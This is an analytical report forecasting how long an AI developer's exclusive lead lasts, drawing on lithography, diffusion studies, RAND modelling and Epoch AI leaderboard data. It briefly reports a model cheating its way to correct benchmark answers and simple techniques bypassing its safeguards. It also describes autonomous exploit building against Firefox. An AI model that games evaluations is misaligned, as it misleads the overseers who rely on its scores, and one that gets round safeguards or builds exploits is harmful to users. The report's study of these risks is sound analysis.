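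Forecasts of a Chinese EUV machine range from two years to more than a decade, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. The government's goal is working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, while people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a commercially viable machine within ten years. They could be right even if the prototype meets either date, since a prototype can make a few chips long before anyone can run a factory with it.

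ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, estimates that China is 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chip technology. The headline of 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年* (2026) presents this as the time China still needs to catch up, but the two can differ. A country 15 years behind could catch up in eight years by avoiding the leader's mistakes, or never catch up if the leader keeps improving.

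Mansfield's ratios give a rough check. ASML took 18 years to get from its prototype to commercial chips. If a Chinese machine took 70% as long, it would reach the same point in late 2037. The middle half of Mansfield's products had ratios between 0.4 and 1.0, which gives a range from 2032 to 2043. The check is rough because it applies data about ordinary products to one of the hardest machines ever built, and because it counts from a prototype rather than from the first research.

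Many of the people quoted have something to gain. Jo's experts suspect that Chinese announcements are meant to attract funding and persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Fouquet wants to keep selling older machines to China, and argues that cutting the country off would make it redouble its own efforts. Reuters' sources say the restrictions have slowed China for years. Both effects are plausible, because a ban takes away equipment and gives the rival a stronger reason to replace it.

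The leader's own estimate may also be too long, as Groves's was for the atomic bomb. Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, when the Shenzhen prototype was already running. His forecast could still be right, but the timing suggests he may not have known how far the project had got.

### Which kind of lead an AI developer has

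Much of one AI model's advantage over another comes from ideas and code, which cost almost nothing to copy once somebody knows them. Employees can take them to a rival or start a new one, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Once a developer sells access to a model, competitors can also study its answers and train their own models on them. In these ways, AI models resemble the products that Mansfield's firms saw copied within a few years. The companies trying to catch up also already have skilled teams.

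An unreleased model is harder to study than a released one. Scherer notes that secrecy works better for processes a company uses internally than for products it sells, and a model that only staff can use is closer to a process. Even a leak after one year, Mansfield's figure, would have come too late to affect Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave selected partners access six weeks after staff first used it. If developers stop releasing their best models, leaks will matter more.

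Computing power is the part of an AI lead most like lithography. New chip factories depend on ASML's machines, and Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports that the company can't meet demand from AI. In *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*, Zafar (2026) reports ASML CEO Fouquet's view that the United States buys 80% of advanced chips. A developer without access to those chips may understand a rival's model perfectly and still be unable to train an equal one. But the leading American developers can all buy advanced chips, so the shortage gives one of them a lead over another only if it has secured a much larger share.

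Tacit skill is harder to classify. Training a large model involves many choices that researchers learn to make through failed attempts, which favours the experienced team. The Shenzhen project suggests that hiring can transfer such skill, although experienced ASML engineers could not replace the missing optics. AI researchers who change jobs usually depend less on their old employer's suppliers, provided the new employer has enough chips. But if a developer's own models do more of its research, some of the know-how will be in the models, and staff who leave will take less of it with them.

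The studies of ordinary products are the closer precedent for a well-funded American rival, and they may overstate the delay because software needs no new factory. ASML's record is more relevant to a country or company that can't get the chips. It may have little relevance to someone who only wants to run an existing model, because that usually takes far less computing power than training one.

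## General-purpose technologies

A company that can buy or run an AI model still has to learn what to do with it. That takes time with any general-purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or computing. Economists use the term for technologies that most of the economy uses, that keep improving, and that lead to further inventions building on them. People put AI in this class because the same models write software, answer customers and help with research, and because each generation makes new products possible.

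Records show that general-purpose technologies took decades to spread. These durations are easy to misuse in a forecast because they measure how slowly people adopted technologies they were free to use, whereas an insider AI advantage depends on keeping people out.

### An average of about forty years

In the two studies below, an adoption lag is the number of years from a technology's invention to its arrival in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average of 45 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. The two averages are not independent, because the later study builds on the earlier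 one's methods and list of technologies.

The average covers a very wide range. In the table, early and late adopters are the countries at the 10th and 90th percentiles of Fink and colleagues' estimates.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | Early adopters | Late adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 | 35 | 171 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 | 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 | 66 |
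| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 36 | 38 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 17 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | −1 | 4 |

Newer technologies have generally reached countries sooner after being invented. Across the whole dataset, a technology invented a century later took about a third as long to arrive, equivalent to the lag halving every 62 years. For technologies invented after 1990, Fink and colleagues find a much faster decline, equivalent to halving every 12 years.

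The recent figures are weak, though. Only three technologies in the data date from after 1990, and all three are generations of mobile network. The data count people within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. The data end in 2023, so no lag for 4G could exceed 14 years, and any country that took longer would be missing. The paper's abstract gives an average of 15 years for technologies since 2000, but its estimates for the only two such technologies are 7 years and 2 years.

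### How economists estimate a lag

Few countries recorded when a technology arrived, so economists infer the date from later figures on its use. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, explain that the curves of use over time have roughly the same shape in every country. A country's curve sits further to the right if the technology arrived later, and lower if people there use it less. The horizontal shift gives the adoption lag.

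In simplified form, the curve is

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*)

where *y* is the logarithm of use in year *t*, *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag. The constant *a* moves the curve up or down, *b* is a steady trend, and *c* sets how strongly use responds to the time since arrival.

The logarithm makes it possible to distinguish a late start from light use. If *c* is 1 and there is no trend, use doubles between the first and second years after arrival but grows by only 10% between the tenth and eleventh. A country where use is low but doubling therefore probably got the technology recently, while one where use is low and growing slowly probably got it long ago and never used it much. Fink and colleagues guess the lags, fit the rest of the curve, re-estimate the lags given that curve, and repeat until the estimates converge.

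The method often fails. It gave plausible and precise estimates for only 57% of the 2,233 combinations of country and technology, and for just 23 of the 110 combinations involving 2G networks. The plausibility test is also generous. It accepts estimated arrival dates up to ten years before the invention, so some countries can have a lag of −1 year for 4G.

### Why a slow adopter is not an excluded one

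Electric cars show most clearly that a long adoption lag does not mean early adopters had a long lead. Their average lag is 37 years, but early and late adopters are only two years apart. The lag is measured from 1973, when General Motors developed a prototype, and almost every country in the sample took up electric cars around 2010. Hariri and Wingender measured lags for weapons from the first state's adoption, but the lags here are measured from invention, so they include years when the technology was not much use to anyone.

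The gap between early and late adopters, such as the 52 years for electricity, doesn't show how long anyone could keep others out. A country without power stations in 1920 lacked money, engineers or customers, rather than permission to build them.

The same long lag can support opposite forecasts about AI. One forecaster sees that electricity took 49 years to reach the average country and concludes that whoever leads in AI will lead for decades. Another concludes that nobody will gain a sudden edge, because the leader will also need decades to put AI to use. A little arithmetic shows what each leaves out. Suppose the holder has a model to itself for *X* years and needs *A* years to turn access into a benefit, while an outsider needs *B* years once it gets access. The holder benefits *A* years after the start and the outsider after *X* + *B*, so the holder's lead in benefits is

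*X* + *B* − *A* years

The first forecaster looks only at *B* and the second only at *A*. If *A* and *B* are equal, they cancel. For example, if the insider has six months of exclusive access and both sides take ten years to adjust, the outsider finishes six months behind. Adoption lags give no information about *X*, the duration of the insider advantage.

Adoption delays matter when one side adjusts much faster than the other. An AI developer's staff may learn to use a new model within weeks, while a hospital takes years. The developer then has a long lead over the hospital, and a hacker could exploit the hospital's slowness well after the model goes on sale. The developer's lead over a rival developer, whose staff also learn within weeks, is roughly *X*.

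### Ding on spread and national power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain lasting economic power from a general-purpose technology more by spreading it through their economies than by inventing it first. In his account of the late nineteenth century, the United States overtook Britain largely because American industry used new machinery more widely, helped by broader training in mechanical engineering.

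For AI, this implies that a developer's lead of a few months will do little for its country's economic position, while a difference in how well countries use AI could last for decades. It gives no estimate of how long exclusive access will last.

One objection to Ding's theory is that some uses of AI don't require the economy to change. A small group could use an unreleased model to break into computer networks, or to help it seize a government. This doesn't refute the theory, which is about which countries grow powerful over decades and is compatible with a secret capability giving someone leverage for a few weeks. But it does mean the theory offers little reassurance to someone worried about a coup.

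### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its capabilities keep improving quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* (discussed in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*) divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations and laws then adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits. For example, a tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate when its maker tested it, but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

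Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust statistics that seem to show fast adoption. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a later guide for their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they sum this up as "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. These figures are too old to describe AI use in late 2026, but they show that people can have access to a technology and still use it little.

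Narayanan and Kapoor's guide concedes that getting AI to its users is now instantaneous, which matters more for duration. Earlier technologies took years to reach users because people had to wait for PCs to become cheaper or for connections to improve. Fink and colleagues report that the United States produced more than 70% of ChatGPT's traffic at launch but only about 25% a month later. Once a developer decides to sell a model, little delays public access. The length of the insider period therefore depends mostly on when the developer makes that decision, and forecasters can't predict it from a history of slow adoption.

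The main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that AI might improve itself. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, treats this as central to the disagreement, because if AI systems design better AI systems, progress could be faster than any precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles to building and using powerful AI are mostly outside the technology, in regulation, institutions and the need to learn from real use, so a better design would not remove them. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself.

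Their reply is stronger for some uses than for others. Second Thoughts contrasts self-driving cars, which needed two decades of road trials, with the game-playing program AlphaZero, which surpassed every human at chess after three hours of playing against itself. A hospital's use of AI is more like self-driving cars. An AI developer's use of its own model is somewhere in between, because software can often be tested immediately but large experiments still need time and computing power.

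Developers have also changed their own work quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots in 2023–2025 and had moved on to agents that wrote entire files by 2025–2026. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that insiders' adjustment time, *A* in the formula above, is a few years at most and may be much less for each new model. Insiders can therefore gain from a model long before the wider economy does, which is consistent with the slow-diffusion thesis.

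### RAND's model of a lead that grows

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, models the opposite possibility, that an early lead in AI reinforces itself. It imagines two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, with AI that can do any work a human can. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in AI quality, adoption and computing hardware.

Leaving hardware aside, and once the initial head start has faded, the gap in quality (*x*) and the gap in use (*z*) change at these rates:

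d*x*/d*t* = *λ*ₓ*x* + *βz*

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* + *λ*_z *z*

If *λ*ₓ is negative, the follower tends to catch up in quality, through imitation for instance. If it is positive, better AI helps the leader build better AI, and the gap widens. The term *β* is how much the leader learns from wider use, and *ρ* is how much better quality encourages wider use. When both *λ*s are negative, the gaps still grow if

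*βρ* > *λ*ₓ*λ*_z

Suppose, as an invented example, that both *λ*s are −0.2. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the gaps eventually shrink by about 10% a year, but if both are 0.3, they grow by about 10% a year. A third route is hardware, when the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres faster than the follower can.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. Sytsma assumed an initial lead of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The ranges below cover two versions of the model, one with slow investment and one with fast.

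| Assumed initial lead | Runs in which the gap tended to grow | Runs that reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 76–80% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 78–80% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 79–80% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 78–80% | 58–62% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but had almost no effect on whether the gap tended to grow, because in the equations the strength of the feedback determines whether the gap grows and the head start only sets its size. In the runs where the gap grew but did not reach 100-fold, the leader's income averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years.

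These percentages largely reflect the ranges Sytsma chose, although they look like probabilities. The simulations drew *λ*ₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62.5% of draws, and a positive value makes the gap grow regardless of the other values. Most of the diverging runs therefore diverged because of the assumed range, and 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap had a positive *λ*ₓ. No historical case supports the upper end of that range, which comes from estimates of how much AI might speed up software research.

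Sytsma cautions that the results describe how such a competition could work and are not forecasts. This is a fair defence of the model, but it means that the 76–80% is not a suitable base rate. In the model, self-improving AI isn't strictly necessary to reach the 100-fold gap, but only 82 runs (about 2% of the total) reached it without self-improving AI, nearly all through investment in hardware.

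The model's most useful result for forecasting duration may be how long dominance takes to develop. Sytsma's online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years when AI improves itself and 14.5 years when it doesn't, though the fastest cases took three years. So even on assumptions that favour the leader, a head start of a few months usually needs years of further growth to become economically overwhelming. The model does not cover military or political power, where a smaller gap might be enough for dominance.

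RAND also describes a leader that uses its AI throughout its economy. A company that keeps its best model for its own staff learns nothing from customers' use of it and earns no revenue from selling it, so it loses much of the feedback from use and from investment. It can still use the model to build the next one, and if a secret lead grows by any of RAND's three routes, this is the most likely.

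## Leads among AI developers since 2023

The closest precedents for an insider AI advantage are earlier leads in AI. They are recent, well dated and fairly numerous, and most have been much shorter than leads in weapons or manufacturing. Their main weakness is that nearly all the records compare released models. An insider advantage begins when staff first use a model, before any release, so the public record covers only part of it.

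### Time at the top

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. In mid-2026 Epoch AI used the index to measure time at the top, meaning how long one model stays ahead of all others. Its researchers picked out every model since March 2023 that outscored all earlier ones, and counted the days from its release to the release of the next such model. These were the longest leads:

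| Model | Developer | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

GPT-4's lead ended on 29 February 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, including Claude 3 Opus, for a median of about seven weeks each. In March 2024, a forecaster looking for a base rate would have had only one completed lead to use, GPT-4's, and would have predicted that the next one would last about a year.

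The last of the 17 leads, held by GPT-5.5 Pro, was still going at the end of June. The other 16 lasted 784 days in total, an average of 49 days each, and the median was about the same. If the hazard rate had been constant, an average of 49 days would imply a median of about 34. The leads were therefore more even in length than a constant hazard rate would predict, probably because developers release new models every few months. A lead that has already lasted two months is more likely to end in the coming week than one that began yesterday.

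Epoch AI's researchers point out several limits of their index. They count any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. Counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen several of the leads. They also recalculate old scores whenever they add benchmarks or models. The index has no reliable scores for models from before 2023, so it can't show whether a lead as long as GPT-4's was normal in earlier years.

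The index is also a limited guide for anyone worried about a particular use, because it averages many skills. A model can lead overall while trailing in hacking or biology.

### Counting developers instead of models

OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 had the two longest leads after GPT-4's. The second took the lead directly from the first, so OpenAI stayed ahead for 194 days. Leads in later periods can also be counted by company, using Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores and release dates.

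| Leading developer | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | Still ahead on 30 June 2026 | At least 201 |

OpenAI led for 611 of these 656 days (93%), although a typical model led for only seven weeks. OpenAI kept replacing its own best model before anyone else could pass it, much as the Medallion fund kept replacing its trading methods. Forecasters should expect one model's lead to last weeks and one developer's lead to last six months or more, at least on this record.

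The developer count is fragile, however, because many of the margins are so small that some leaders changed when Epoch AI recalculated its scores. In the October 2025 scores, the June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of OpenAI's o3, by 146.1 to 144.2. By mid-2026, o3 was ahead, by 147.1 to 146.2. OpenAI's run of 216 days depends on the later scores. In the May 2026 scores, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model for two weeks from 19 February 2026. Epoch AI's scores from a few weeks later put it 1.6 points lower, which erased that lead and made OpenAI's latest run unbroken.

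The lead changed again in the second half of 2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174. The previous high was Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's last run in the table therefore lasted between 201 and 333 days, depending on whether another developer had passed it between July and November. By early December, Fable 5.2's lead was at most 26 days old.

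Epoch AI has also begun to estimate how likely one model is to be better than another. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. Counting a lead only when this chance is at least, say, 95% would be more useful for forecasting, because it would ignore changes of leader that might be noise.

### How far behind open-weight models are

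A developer's time at the top ends when any other developer passes it. The time open-weight models take to catch up matters more for the worry that dangerous capabilities will spread, because developers can't withdraw these models or control who uses them after release. Estimates of this lag range from three to ten months. The main ones come from Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute, whose *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's own figure for hacking.

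| Estimate | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall index, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Dates of reaching fixed scores, 2026 | Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| Dates of reaching fixed scores, 2026 | Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |
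| AISI, internal tests | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking, open models from April and June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, the best open model | 6–7 months |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The researchers resampled the benchmark results many times, and the open model counted as having plausibly caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This generous rule gives a lag of four months. When they required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

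The October 2025 estimate also counts a near match as catching up. It treats DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese open-weight model, as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. Under a rule like this, uncertain scores make the lag look shorter, because a large difference can still fall within the margin of error. The lag also varied widely around Epoch AI's average of 3.5 months, which had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For part of 2024 there was no gap, because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until o1-mini came out.

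The choice of test matters at least as much. Instead of using an index, one can measure the time between the first closed model reaching a given score on a benchmark and the first open model reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview reached several such scores on 12 September 2024 and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 reached them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 of these comparisons on 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions.

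The likely reason is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests, whether on purpose or because the questions are in their training data. Epoch AI makes the same point about its own index and warns that the lags it reports may be too short. Lags measured on private tests could be too long, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured copy will score lower than the original. Private tests are still probably the better guide to new problems, which nobody can have tuned a model to solve.

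AISI compared the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models with that of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated corporate network that Mythos had broken through, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. These two results give the range of four to seven months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2 similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, but closer in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months before it.

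The other model that AISI tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model at hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore lagged the best closed models on that test by more than seven months, which is outside AISI's headline range. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

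The starting date also differs between estimates. AISI counts back from the open model's release. Barry's estimate concerns a later model, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Mantell and Stewart say it scored about the same as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". If they were counting back from October, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of mid-March to mid-April. Counted from its release, its lag would be about five months, well within AISI's range. The apparent rise in the lag since the summer may therefore result from the different starting dates.

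The lag for other skills and other outsiders is sometimes longer. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed by about seven months in a September 2026 test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. An earlier estimate in the same collection found that, as of August 2025, people with only a home computer could run models that matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

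All these estimates measure gaps that open models have closed or almost closed. They leave out censored cases, which are capabilities that no open model has matched. This was a serious problem in the summer of 2026, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

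### How rivals catch up

Developers who fall behind have several ways to catch up, and most are easier once the leader has released its model.

| Channel | What the outsider needs | Does it work on an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | A paper, or a demonstration that something is possible | Only if the developer publishes |
| Staff moves | A researcher who knows how the leader did it | Yes |
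| Distillation | Many of the model's answers, to train on | Not until someone outside has access |
| Theft | The file of parameters, and chips to run it | Yes |
| Computing power | Enough chips to do the research independently | Yes, but slowly |

Published research spread the most important advance of this period, training models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its method for o1 secret, but the release showed rivals that such training worked. When DeepSeek released R1 four months later, it published a paper explaining its own method, so every other developer could copy it. OpenAI's secrecy lost most of its value once one competitor worked out the idea and shared it, as happened with GCHQ's secret work on public-key cryptography.

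Staff moves are common, even at the top of the industry. In June 2026, Louie reported in *TAI #210* that Noam Shazeer had joined OpenAI. Shazeer had helped lead the work on Google's Gemini models and was one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It is hard to measure how much time such a move saves the new employer, because outsiders can't see what the employer would have known anyway.

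Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is cheap, and a developer that sells access to a model can make it harder but can't rule it out. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a strong general model, but a joint test by the UK AI Security Institute and the American CAISI (2026) found it far below the newest frontier models in hacking. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain this pattern. A model trained on another's answers can learn only the skills that appear in them, and Anthropic tries to stop Claude from giving answers about hacking. The pattern fits the accusation but doesn't prove it, because a developer that had put little effort into hacking skills would get similar results.

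Outsiders can't distill a model until they have access to it, so a developer that keeps a model to itself closes off one of the cheapest ways to catch up. But theft can end an insider advantage before release. It would hardly show up in the data, because a government that stole a model's parameters would have good reason to use the copy secretly, and the leader would still appear to be alone.

The last channel, computing power, favours the United States. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone there, and about 10% to China. This probably helps explain why Chinese models have stayed months behind even though their developers know most of the same methods.

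But GLM-5.3 shows that a shortage of chips doesn't always prevent a quick gain. Z.ai announced it only 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. Developers usually train a base model on an enormous quantity of text, then improve it in a further stage called post-training. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". If a capability can come from post-training alone, a rival with a decent base model may be much closer to achieving it than the rival's earlier scores suggest.

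### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the closest precedent for a dangerous model that insiders have and outsiders want. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations. Logan Graham, head of the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, forecast that rivals would release similar models in 6 to 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after the announcement. If GPT-5.5 was similar to Mythos, even the short end of Graham's forecast was about eleven times the actual gap.

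GPT-5.5 probably did match Mythos Preview in general ability. Epoch AI has no overall score for Mythos Preview, but it gives Fable 5, the public version with safeguards, a score of 161.0. GPT-5.5 scores 158.6, and GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version released the same day in April, scores 161.3. OpenAI's customers could therefore buy a model as good overall as Fable 5 almost seven weeks before Anthropic's customers could buy Fable 5.

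The AISI and Epoch AI tests described earlier suggest that OpenAI matched Anthropic's February model at hacking within weeks but did not fully match its April model.

OpenAI may have closed the remaining gap by August. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it published results for ExploitBench, a test of whether models can write working attacks on real software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GLM-5.3. This evidence is limited because Fable 5 has safeguards that restrict hacking and the comparison did not include the full Mythos 5. If GPT-5.6 Sol counts as the first real match for Mythos, it appeared no more than 129 days after the Mythos announcement, again less than the six months at the short end of Graham's range.

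GLM-5.3 is also the best candidate for the first open-weight model to match Mythos. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but, according to Axios, held back the parameters for two weeks while selected security partners used it. That puts the open release at the end of August, almost five months after Anthropic announced Mythos and about six months after its staff first used it. Alex Stamos had guessed in April that it would take about six months, which was about right.

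Anthropic's researchers accepted that the head start was over. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos "have now arrived." Like Mythos, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Although Anthropic has an interest in showing that unrestricted models are dangerous, it has no obvious reason to concede that a Chinese competitor has caught up.

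An experiment by Epoch AI illustrates what outsiders could now do. Programmers often publish the fix for a flaw before the fix reaches users, and an attacker can study it to work out the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes for Firefox, a web browser with about 200 million users. Without human help, the model built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 per version. The same approach failed against Chrome.

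Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 came near Mythos without equalling it:

- In the Firefox experiment the published fixes showed the model where to look, whereas Mythos found flaws that nobody had known about.
- Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes Anthropic's results as a near match.
- The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out attacks with several stages, but also that it reached some correct answers by cheating, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports. Its benchmark scores may therefore flatter it.

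So the length of the Mythos advantage depends heavily on which outsider one has in mind.

| Who caught up | Date in 2026 | Since staff first used Mythos (24 February) | Since the announcement (7 April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's customers, with GPT-5.5 (a rough match) | 23 April | 58 days | 16 days |
| Anthropic's customers, with Fable 5 (hacking restricted) | 9 June | 105 days | 63 days |
| Anyone, with GLM-5.3 (a near match in hacking) | End of August | About 6 months | Almost 5 months |

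Graham's forecast was about rivals in general, and for them it was too long. He had seen Mythos's abilities before almost anyone else but, like Groves with the atomic bomb, had much less information about how close his competitors were. The forecast could still be right if "similar" means an open-weight model that fully equals the April version of Mythos, since the evidence doesn't show that one had appeared within six months.

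The dates for OpenAI are also upper limits because they are based on the day OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale, and its staff must have had the model before then. OpenAI may already have been testing something close to Mythos when Anthropic announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release.

### Models the public has not seen

Developers rarely disclose when their staff first used a model. A few cases have at least one firm date.

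| Model | When the developer had it | When outsiders could use it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when OpenAI finished training it | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3 | By 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it | 16 April 2025 | At least 117 days |
| OpenAI's experimental mathematics model | By 19 July 2025 | No release planned for several months | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | 105 days |
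| The model behind OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts | By 6 October 2026 | Unreleased when the manuscripts appeared | Unknown |

OpenAI announced that its 2025 mathematics model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. That was enough for a gold medal. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score with a version of Gemini. Outsiders could not use either model when it was announced. A developer can thus have an advantage over the public for months while having hardly any over a competitor.

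The 2026 case involved original research. In October, Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Because of an error, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them. Outsiders could read the results but could not question the model themselves. The manuscripts show that staff had the model by 6 October, but not how much earlier they got it.

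These cases are not typical. Companies announce unreleased models when they have an impressive result, and Anthropic disclosed its dates for Mythos because it was explaining an unusual decision. The table would omit both a model that staff used for three weeks before an ordinary release and one that a company kept completely secret for a year. The three known gaps, of about 15 weeks, 17 weeks and seven months, are examples and can't be used to estimate the average.

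The effect on the published lags is easy to work out. Suppose *L* is the time from the leader's release to the outsider's release of an equal model. The leader's staff had their model for *a* before releasing it, and the outsider's staff had theirs for *b*. The true catch-up time between the two staffs is

*L* + *a* − *b*

If both companies test their models for equally long, *a* and *b* cancel, and the published lag is about right. That is a reasonable assumption for two large American developers. But somebody who has to wait for an open-weight release gets nothing from the outsider's private period, so for that person the lag is

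*L* + *a*

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for 15 weeks when Fable 5 came out on 9 June. GLM-5.3 followed about 11 weeks later, at the end of August, so people waiting for an open-weight model were about 26 weeks behind Anthropic's staff. An observer who knew only the public release dates would have found a lag of about 11 weeks.

Public data miss the gap between internal and public models because independent testers can't score a model until they have access to it, and they date it from its release. Epoch AI's data include Google's AI Co-Mathematician, marked as unreleased, and an early version of Mythos Preview, but neither has an index score. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may underestimate how far open-weight models lag because companies don't always release their best models.

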